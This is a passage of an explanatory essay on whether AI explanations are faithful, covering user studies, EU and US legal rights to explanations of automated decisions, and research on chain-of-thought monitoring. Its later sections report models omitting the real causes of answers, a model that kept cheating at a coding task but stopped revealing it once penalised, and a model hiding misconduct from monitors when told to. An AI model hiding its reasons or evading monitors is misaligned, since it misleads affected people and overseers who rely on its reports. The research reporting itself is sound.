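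Participants agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers that came with inconsistent explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. No explanation of a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether one would also lead people to reject right answers. If contradictions do alert people to wrong answers, those answers will be harder to detect when a model writes more consistent explanations for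 them.

Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favoured longer, more detailed explanations, and they think training on human preferences has pushed models towards giving such explanations. They limited every response in their experiment to one paragraph of at most 180 words, so it does not test the effect of length.

### Contesting a decision and repairing it

Measuring accuracy on separate questions misses much of what people want explanations for. Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions, and accept that explanations can help developers find faults, auditors check compliance and experts learn from a model that outperforms them. A faithful explanation is more useful for these purposes. For example, the tenant could keep this week's appointment after seeing the quotation about Thursday, but would need to know about the no-reply address to stop the assistant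 from hiding the next notice.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue that a system is explainable only if people can use what it shows them to test, challenge and correct it. They imagine a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. It adds 1 point for an abnormal heart tracing, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that signals heart damage) and 0.5 for being over 65, subtracts 1 if there is a clear cause outside the heart, and sends anyone with at least 2 points. A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing has 1.5 points, too few to be sent. When the troponin result comes back raised, the score becomes 2.5, and the nurse can tell the doctor exactly what changed the decision.

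The clinic then switches to a chatbot. The doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result were different, and the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. It gives sensible reasons, but staff cannot hold it to any of them. Pafla and colleagues wrote both conversations themselves, so the example illustrates their standard but doesn't show how often chatbots fail to meet it. More worryingly, they say that users of current products can object to an explanation, but their corrections seldom lead to an immediate change that they can inspect.

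This is a good reply to anyone who judges explanations by accuracy alone, but it needs its own evidence. Researchers could test it by letting people correct a system and then counting how often it repeated the same mistake. In the experiments by Bansal, Buçinca and Kim and their colleagues, participants could reject an answer but could not change how the system would handle the next one.

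## Who requires an explanation, and what do they accept as one?

People in experiments rarely lose anything when an AI is wrong, but someone refused a loan by a lender's software does, and may need to know the reason in order to contest the refusal. No company has to follow Guideline 11, but laws in the European Union and the United States require some organisations to explain such decisions. Developers of language models have also written rules about how honestly their models should explain their own behaviour.

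### The right to "meaningful information"

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use information about people. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

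Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must provide it.

The tenant probably can't use this right against the email assistant, because missing a plumber's visit is hard to compare with a refusal of credit. The tenant would have a better case if the letting agency's software had rejected the application for the flat with no human involved.

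A company that only supplies a score can also owe an explanation. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA*. Under that ruling, calculating a probability about someone is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to do business with that person. *SCHUFA* did not determine how much the scoring company has to reveal.

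### A phone contract for ten euros a month

That question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from a dispute in Vienna. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. The credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her automatically, and the operator relied on its finding that she could not afford the contract.

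CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court found this insufficient because CK could not tell how the firm had arrived at her score. The firm disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough.

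CK then asked the Vienna administrative court to enforce the decision. An expert whom the court appointed thought the firm should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the firm to supply a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after CK's. She could then have checked whether the firm had described its method accurately.

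The information CK received showed that she had very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the firm's information was false. It asked the Court of Justice how much a controller must disclose and whether the person must be able to verify it.

### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The controller must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The system's complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining it.

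A controller can't meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. For example, a printout of Priority Inbox's several hundred features and weights would be perfectly faithful but almost useless to someone reading it for the first time. The Court tied the standard to the purpose of the right, which is to let people challenge a decision, and they can't do that well without understanding the reasons for it.

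The Court suggested a simpler explanation for cases like CK's. The Vienna court could accept the result of a counterfactual test, in which the firm tells her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender requires 600 points and an applicant has 580. The lender might write that three years at the current address instead of one would have raised the score to 605. The applicant could then correct a wrong date or argue that a recent move is weak evidence of whether someone pays their bills.

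Such an explanation can still mislead if the controller chooses which change to report. A slightly higher income might also have raised the score above 600, or the applicant's postcode might have mattered much more than the length of residence. A lender that wanted to avoid an argument about postcodes could truthfully mention the address history and leave the postcode out. The Court did not discuss this kind of selection, but a controller that concealed the main factor would have trouble claiming that it had explained the principles it applied.

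The suggestion is useful for language models because a controller can change the input and rerun the system without having to read the model's internal calculations or ask the model for its reasons. The controller would need enough runs to separate the effect of the change from chance.

### Who can check the explanation?

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. CK had been refused despite a favourable score, and the Court said that if the Vienna court confirmed that the real assessment differed from the one the firm had shown her, the firm would have to explain the difference and how it had produced the real result.

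But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, and it did not give CK everything she would need to check the explanation herself. Another part of Article 15 lets people check whether their personal data are correct. Checking whether the firm described its method truthfully may require the formula or other people's scores, which the firm may be entitled to withhold. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the information she received pointed to the opposite result. If the firm had sent her a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she would probably have had no reason to doubt it.

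Regulators and courts can see more than the person seeking an explanation. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work. The Court also ruled that a controller who claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a country cannot decide the outcome of every such conflict in advance. The GDPR's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that set out its aims, add that protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

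A lender can show its full method to a judge and give the applicant a shorter account. This partly addresses Amershi and colleagues' concern that explaining a ranking helps people manipulate it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Many organisations use AI to advise a person who makes the final decision, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not clearly cover those cases. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some of them in *Article 86*. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces the text.

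Article 86 of the Act gives a right to an explanation to anyone affected by a decision that a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) bases on the system's output. The system must be listed as high-risk in Annex III, which includes systems for assessing creditworthiness and choosing job applicants. Article 86 excludes the listed systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

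The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the "main elements of the decision". This may be less than CK received under the GDPR. For example, an employer could tell an unsuccessful applicant that software had ranked 300 applications and a manager had read the top twenty. That would accurately describe the AI's role, but it wouldn't explain why the software ranked this applicant 212th. Whether the employer must also give that reason depends on how courts interpret "main elements".

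*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, takes the broader view and argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. BEUC campaigned for the right and has an interest in a generous reading, but the Court of Justice reasoned in much the same way about the GDPR. If the ranking decided who lost the job, an explanation that omitted the reasons for it would give the applicant little to contest.

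Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore suggests in an opinion article that Article 86 may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. That is probably right for fully automated refusals such as CK's, but Article 86 could matter more where a loan officer reads a score before deciding.

### When does Article 86 apply?

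Before the Act was amended, it seemed clear that Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) gave that as the general starting date and included Chapter IX, which contains the article. Austria's social affairs ministry gave consumers the same date in *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025).

In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation. It does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains the right to an explanation in Article 86. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, provisions without their own date still apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm A&O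 Shearman reads the timetable the same way in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), though it does not discuss Article 86. On this reading, people have had the right to an explanation since August 2026.

Companies have two arguments that the Article 86 duty to explain starts only in December 2027. First, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act. A deployer could therefore claim that no system has that status yet. Second, under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply, the Act will cover its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date. Every system in use in autumn 2026 is already on the market, so on a literal reading Article 86 would bind nobody for now. A private company could escape the duty for longer by leaving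 an old system unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The reasons for the delay count against these arguments. The European Parliament and Council say that technical standards were late and that countries were slow to set up the responsible authorities. Those problems affect how companies build and certify a system, but a bank needs no technical standard to tell a customer what part its software played in refusing a loan. August 2026 seems the better reading, though a deployer would have a serious case for December 2027 until a court settles the matter. The delay does not affect the GDPR, so someone in CK's position can demand an explanation whichever date is right.

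Enforcement may not depend on individuals alone. As A&O Shearman note, consumer organisations can now bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but since the 1970s it has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

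Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for turning down an applicant. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the required score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. It gives the example of "age of automobile," which a lender must disclose as a reason even if the applicant can't see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the lender must give the faithful reason even when it is not plausible.

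The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

With a points system, a lender still has to decide which factors were the principal ones. The commentary accepts several methods. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Some invented figures, with a pass mark of 70, show that the choice matters:

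| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 22 | 24 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 45 | 72 | 88 |

The applicant loses the most points on length of residence (12) when compared with applicants who narrowly passed, and on income (18) when compared with all applicants. Both factors lowered the score, so a notice that listed either one first would be accurate. The law requires the stated reasons to be real causes but allows more than one fair way to rank them.

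A language model does not assign points for income or residence, so a lender that used one to refuse credit would have no points to compare in this way. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Some lenders use a separate method to estimate afterwards which factors drove a model's output. The Bureau warned that these estimates are approximations and that lenders must be able to confirm their accuracy. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders can't pick the nearest reason from the Bureau's sample form if the real one is not listed.

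These circulars are guidance, which is much easier to withdraw than a law. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check that both circulars are still in effect before relying on them. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on either circular.

### Rules that developers write for their models

The European and American laws apply to organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published rules for the models themselves and use them in training. These rules don't give users a legal right to an explanation, but they apply to ordinary conversations that the laws don't cover, including the one between the tenant and the email assistant.

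Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Claude should not lie or create false impressions, including about its own reasoning. It may explore ideas freely in written reasoning before it answers, but that reasoning should lead into the answer and reflect the real reasons for it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since. The editions from late 2025 also tell the model not to mislead users, and ask for final answers consistent with the outcome of its reasoning. But OpenAI treats the full chain of thought as confidential and shows users a summary at most. It says this is because the text may contain material that would break its rules in an answer, and because competitors could benefit from it. A user who sees only a summary has to trust that it is accurate.

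Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires its models to fully explain a refusal. Anthropic wants Claude to be open about declining and not to pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best effort, but Claude may keep its reasons to itself. OpenAI prefers short refusals that do not lecture the user. By contrast, a lender in the United States that refuses credit may not withhold its reasons from the applicant.

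Both companies also let operators keep their instructions confidential. Suppose the hidden line about automated notices caused the assistant to bury the landlord's message. The assistant may decline to reveal the line, but it should not blame the words "Dear resident". It could reply that it has instructions it cannot share. The tenant would then know that the explanation was incomplete, but would have no equivalent of the Vienna court to inspect the instructions and decide whether the operator had good grounds for secrecy.

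### Would an unfaithful explanation pass?

Suppose a bank's language model rejects a loan application because of a gap in the applicant's address history. When the bank asks why, the model replies that the applicant's income is irregular. This is true and would be a sensible reason for caution, but it was not the reason for the rejection.

The bank could not properly give the customer this reply as its reason. The GDPR requires it to explain the principles it actually applied, and Regulation B requires its reasons to accurately describe the factors it considered. Both requirements apply whether or not anyone meant to deceive the customer. Article 86 is less explicit, but a false account of the main elements of a decision is hard to call meaningful. A bank that relied on Article 86 alone might give a true account of its procedure without explaining why the model produced its output.

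The developers' rules are harder to apply to the same reply. The model would clearly have broken them if it had written in its chain of thought that it would hide the address gap behind a better-sounding reason. But a model can also give the wrong reason without intending to deceive, because "irregular income" is likely to follow the word "because" in a letter about a loan. A rule against lying does not obviously forbid such a mistake. Anthropic's request that written reasoning reflect the real reasons does cover it, but this is an aim of training, and a model can fall short of it without anyone noticing.

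A model that cannot determine why it rejected the application could satisfy both developers by reporting that, but the bank would still have to give the customer a reason.

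## Does a model's written reasoning show why it answered?

A bank that needs a reason for its model's decision might look in the chain of thought. This text resembles the explanation that Guideline 11 requires because it is in ordinary language, concerns one applicant, and may go through the income, debts and address history before reaching a decision. The decision can also depend on this text, but not on a reason the model gives only when someone asks later.

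Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for interpreting the model reliably. About a quarter of the research papers they examined treated it as a way to interpret models. The share was higher in fields where mistakes can do serious harm, at 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

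A chain of thought can fail as an explanation by omitting a cause. The bank's model might reject an applicant because of a gap in the address history while its text mentions only the irregular income. It can also fail by including steps that did not affect the answer. The text might compare the applicant's debts and income in detail, although the model would have rejected the application whatever that comparison showed.

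### The hint test

Researchers seldom know the real cause of a model's answer, so they plant one and see whether the model mentions it. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that favours another option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
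4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. When the researchers add hints, it keeps its first answer on 55 questions, moves to the hinted option on 40 and moves to another option on 5. Its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of the 40 cases, a rate of 25 per cent. The 55 unchanged answers don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

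Five answers changed to one of the two unhinted options, which shows that some answers change by chance. Chance probably also accounts for two or three of the 40 changes to the hinted option. The hint would then explain only about 37 of them, and the rate would be nearer 27 per cent.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid describes one experiment, which gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose right answer was always A. The examples contained nothing false, but their pattern influenced the models' later answers. TecnoAndroid illustrates this with a quiz about Australia's capital in which option A is Sydney. A model might choose Sydney and cite the city's fame as the reason, without mentioning the pattern.

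### How often models mention the hint

In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers (Chen, Benton and colleagues) used six kinds of hint to test whether two models that write long chains of thought mention the hints that change their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not necessarily more complete.

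The Anthropic team also trained the model further by rewarding correct final answers, which raised the rate modestly before it levelled off. When training instead led models to exploit hints for a higher reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. Rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

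Young also scored the same cases by a second method, which searched the text for telltale words such as "professor" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. A panel of three other models judged the cases without a match. The two methods disagree considerably:

| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
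| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data file marks it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint, which put the target answer first among the options, changed too few answers for Young to include it in this comparison.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and stating that it influenced the answer. A model might write that a professor favours C and that it will check, then give other reasons for C. The word search would count this as an acknowledgment, but Claude Sonnet 4 might not, because it had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

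Young's conclusion that models acknowledge social pressure least often and rule-breaking most often holds only for the scores from Claude Sonnet 4. Under the other scoring method, they acknowledged an expert's opinion most often. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, although Young says the ranking of the models is stable. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Every model in both studies left out some of the influences on its answers, but a buyer can learn little from a single percentage about how often a product will do so.

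### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Few users add misleading hints to their questions, so these tests might exaggerate the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for causes that models left out of their reasoning, without planting any hints. They asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers No to both must be wrong once, and its two chains of thought show how it justified the contradictory answers.

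One pair of questions was about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, it argued that "south of" meant little for places on different continents. Someone who read only one of these two arguments might find it persuasive.

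Arcuschin and colleagues tested fifteen leading models of the time on 4,834 such pairs, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- its answers to that group of questions leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points;
- the question it answered worse was one whose right answer went against that leaning.

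A model that answered No ten times to one question and five times to its opposite would just meet the first condition.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at about 13 per cent. DeepSeek R1 had 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with longer reasoning on had 0.04 per cent (two pairs). Arcuschin and colleagues think a model's leaning towards Yes or No often decided its answer, and the model then wrote an argument to fit. They accept that different wording might instead lead a model to retrieve different facts. The evidence against this alternative is that models sometimes kept their facts for one question and changed them for its opposite, and that the researchers could partly detect the leaning in a model's activations before it wrote any reasoning.

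Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore failed to mention most of the hints that changed its answers, yet almost never contradicted itself on ordinary questions. Both results can hold because the hint test's rate is calculated only over cases in which a known cause changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues calculate theirs over all their pairs, including those in which nothing improper influenced the model.

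In the invented example, the model followed the hint without mentioning it on 30 of 100 questions, which is 30 per cent of all questions but 75 per cent of those where it followed the hint. If it had followed the hint on only four questions and failed to mention it on three, the share of all questions would fall to 3 per cent, but the other figure would still be 75 per cent. For the ordinary questions, the share of all questions can't be converted into a share of affected answers, because nobody knows how often a leaning affected the answer without producing a contradiction. A rate of 0.04 per cent doesn't mean that the other 99.96 per cent of the reasoning was faithful, because a model that used the same unmentioned shortcut for both questions and got both right would pass.

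### Steps that did no work

Researchers can find steps that made no difference by cutting the reasoning short. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), truncated chains of thought after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the tenant's email assistant labels the landlord's message unimportant after one sentence of reasoning and still does after eight, the last seven probably didn't decide the label.

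They add that such reasoning can still be true, because a model may settle on its answer early and then correctly report why. Reasoning that affects the answer may also be an incomplete account of it.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found that models sometimes gave the right answer to a hard mathematics problem with a supposed proof in which one step did not follow from the previous ones. When the researchers showed the same model that step in a separate run, it classified the step as illogical. The written proof was therefore not what had produced the answer.

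In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava found that hints a model never mentioned could still change its answer by way of its chain of thought. For example, a professor's preference for C might lead the model to write down facts that favour C, and those facts might then lead it to choose C. Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate stage from the part that bypasses it. They warn against relying on hint tests alone, since a chain of thought that fails one may still have helped to produce the answer.

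This would not help the bank much. If the address gap led the model to focus on the irregular income, and the irregular income led to the rejection, the text would include a real cause, but the applicant would still not learn about the gap.

### Notes on a whiteboard

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers a different way to think about a model's written reasoning. Co-author Yoav Goldberg had earlier warned, with Jacovi, against confusing plausible explanations with faithful ones. The paper describes a person working on a problem at a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. A sensible person would write what they would need next, such as a partial result or a private abbreviation. The board would not record every calculation, and a visitor might misread the abbreviations.

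A language model works under similar limits, because it adds one token per round and only the text carries information from one round to the next. Software often stores internal numbers to save time, but the model could recompute them from the text. Levy and colleagues therefore call the text a state, meaning the information a process needs to continue, rather than a log of what it has already done.

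They illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems. The program writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, and then uses them to compute 42:

$$42 = 1\times14 + 1\times5 + 2\times2 + 5\times1 + 14\times1$$

The model needs the earlier numbers to calculate the next one, but a reader who sees only the list doesn't learn the formula. Another version of the model could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 instead of 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and work just as well.

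The comparison shows that a chain of thought can be useful to a model without explaining its answer, but not that models use private codes. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on ordinary language may lead models to use words in their ordinary senses. Their unqualified claim that the text is not a faithful explanation goes further than the experiments support. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that faithfulness comes in degrees, and a model that acknowledges nine hints in ten gives a better account than one that acknowledges four.

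According to TecnoAndroid, a 2026 editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence* argues that nobody can assume a model's written steps match the process that produced its answer. A plausible explanation needs to be examined and does not prove what happened inside the system.

### When the answer needs the written steps

One reply to the sceptics is that a model sometimes needs its written reasoning to reach an answer. Someone who needs a partial result in the next interval has to write it on the whiteboard. In the same way, if a task takes more calculation than a model can do while producing one token, the model has to do some of it in the text. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made this argument in 2025. They pointed out that earlier failures involved questions the models could answer without written reasoning, so the text may not have affected the answers. They expected the text to be much better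 evidence when the model cannot reach the answer without it.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, accept that reasoning a model must write out to reach its answer cannot be an afterthought, but show that it can still omit a cause of the answer. A model may need to write out one part of a task but not another. In their example, a model that diagnoses patients needs written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units. The patient's age could affect the diagnosis within the computation of a single token and never appear in the text.

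To measure this, they compared a model's answers with and without one detail of the case. Let $p_1$ be the share of runs that reach the correct diagnosis when the detail is present, and $p_0$ the share when it is absent. If the model does better with the detail, then at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct answers depended on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is right in 50 per cent of runs when the record gives the patient's sex and in 40 per cent when it does not. Then $R$ is 20 per cent, so the reasoning should mention the influence of sex in at least a fifth of the correct answers. The researchers applied this to cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct answer without written reasoning.

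One study tested four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families. On a difficult thyroid diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers that needed written reasoning, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24 per cent. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Sex can be a proper consideration in a diagnosis, so the problem is that the reasoning left it out.

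Bürger and colleagues count only details that changed the rate of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points. This partly answers the objection that no readable text can list every influence, but they still have to assume that such a detail is important enough to mention. Their method also cannot show which individual answers a detail affected. A developer could learn from it that an email assistant often relies on the sender's address without mentioning it, but not whether it did so with the landlord's message.

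They expect the written reasoning to become reliable when using a detail requires many written steps. If the bank's model had to add up eighteen months of irregular payments, the sums would probably appear in its reasoning. A gap in the address history requires no sums, so it could determine the decision without being mentioned.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on hard problems. These ratings show that the text justifies the answer well, but they don't show that it gives the cause. A model that chose option C because of a professor's hint would still score highly if it wrote a complete argument for C.

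### A decline in OpenAI's newest model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model has lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how accurately an observer can work out what a model did, or why, from what it writes and does.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra performed a task, and a second model answered a question about Astra's behaviour, sometimes from the chain of thought alone. In one group of tests, which resembled the hint test, the researchers changed something in the task, and the second model had to judge whether the change had influenced Astra's answer. The second model scored higher for detecting real influences and for not reporting false ones.

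Astra's chains of thought scored lower than its predecessor's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that leaves out or weakens the relevant evidence. It also found that Astra more often wrote almost nothing. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more.

Two tests remained worse even at greater lengths, one on destructive actions and one, called Patient Opinion, on health questions. In both, the change altered the pattern of Astra's answers, but the reasons Astra wrote looked unrelated to the change. This is the more serious failure for anyone who wants an explanation, because a reader given a convincing reason has little cause to look for another.

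In one of the same tests, Patient Opinion, Astra's final answers cited the change more often than its predecessor's did, which OpenAI regards as a clear gain in faithfulness. A reader would have learned more about an answer's cause from the answer itself than before, but less from the reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes hide misconduct from monitors when told to, but apparently not on tasks that required written reasoning.

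OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, but it had little to gain from reporting a decline. It had also treated the written reasoning as worth protecting. Several of its researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

### How training changes the text

This fragility comes partly from how models learn to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes whatever preceded a rewarded answer more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it does not favour a true account of how the model got there. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that he doubted such training encouraged faithful chains of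 thought. The small and short-lived gains in Anthropic's 2025 study fit his view.

Rewarding a model directly for what its reasoning says can make that reasoning less revealing. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Αλυσίδες σκέψεις* (2025), a Greek newspaper's account of a Financial Times report, describes tests in which OpenAI trained a model not to write about misbehaviour in its reasoning. The model kept cheating at a software task but stopped revealing it. If the bank's developer penalised every mention of an address gap, the mentions might disappear while the gap still affected decisions.

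Developers face a similar difficulty when they reward a model for reasoning that looks faithful. The grader, a person or program, normally sees the reasoning but not the computation that produced the answer, so it can reward only what seems plausible. To reward faithfulness itself, developers would need cases where they know what caused the answer, such as prompts with planted hints. Even then, the model might learn to mention only that kind of cause.

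Some newer models reveal more in their written reasoning than older ones. In Young's tests, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged more hints than the older DeepSeek R1, and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged more than the older QwQ-32B. Both results held under both scoring methods. Young did not isolate the cause, so developers can't tell from the comparison which change in training to copy.

### What users get to see

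Most users see less of a model's written reasoning than researchers do. OpenAI's users see a summary at most, and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in June 2025 that the same was true of ordinary users of Anthropic's chatbot, while the developers could read the whole text. A summary can leave out the real cause of an answer even when the reasoning mentions it. As a hypothetical example, if the reasoning mentioned the cause in 70 per cent of cases and the summary kept it in 80 per cent of those, users would see it in only 56 per cent of all cases.

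A user who reads only the final answer may see even less. Young searched for words that referred to the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this difference as suppression, but the models were instructed to select exactly one option, and an answer of little more than a letter has no room for reasons.

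A model's answer sometimes contradicts its written reasoning. The Greek report gives an example from METR, a non-profit research group. Someone asked Claude whether one coding technique was more elegant than others for a certain task. Claude disagreed in its chain of thought but called the technique elegant in its answer.

The tenant could miss the real reason in the same way. The assistant's full reasoning might mention the no-reply address, while the on-screen summary mentions only that the message looked like a circular. The model's developer could find the address in the full text, but the tenant would have to ask the assistant.

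## Can a model say afterwards why it did something?

If the tenant asks the assistant why it hid the landlord's message, it will almost certainly give a reason. Such a reply is a self-explanation, the text a language model writes when someone asks why it gave an answer or took an action. Sarkar argues that these replies can't explain the model's behaviour. He calls them "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe.

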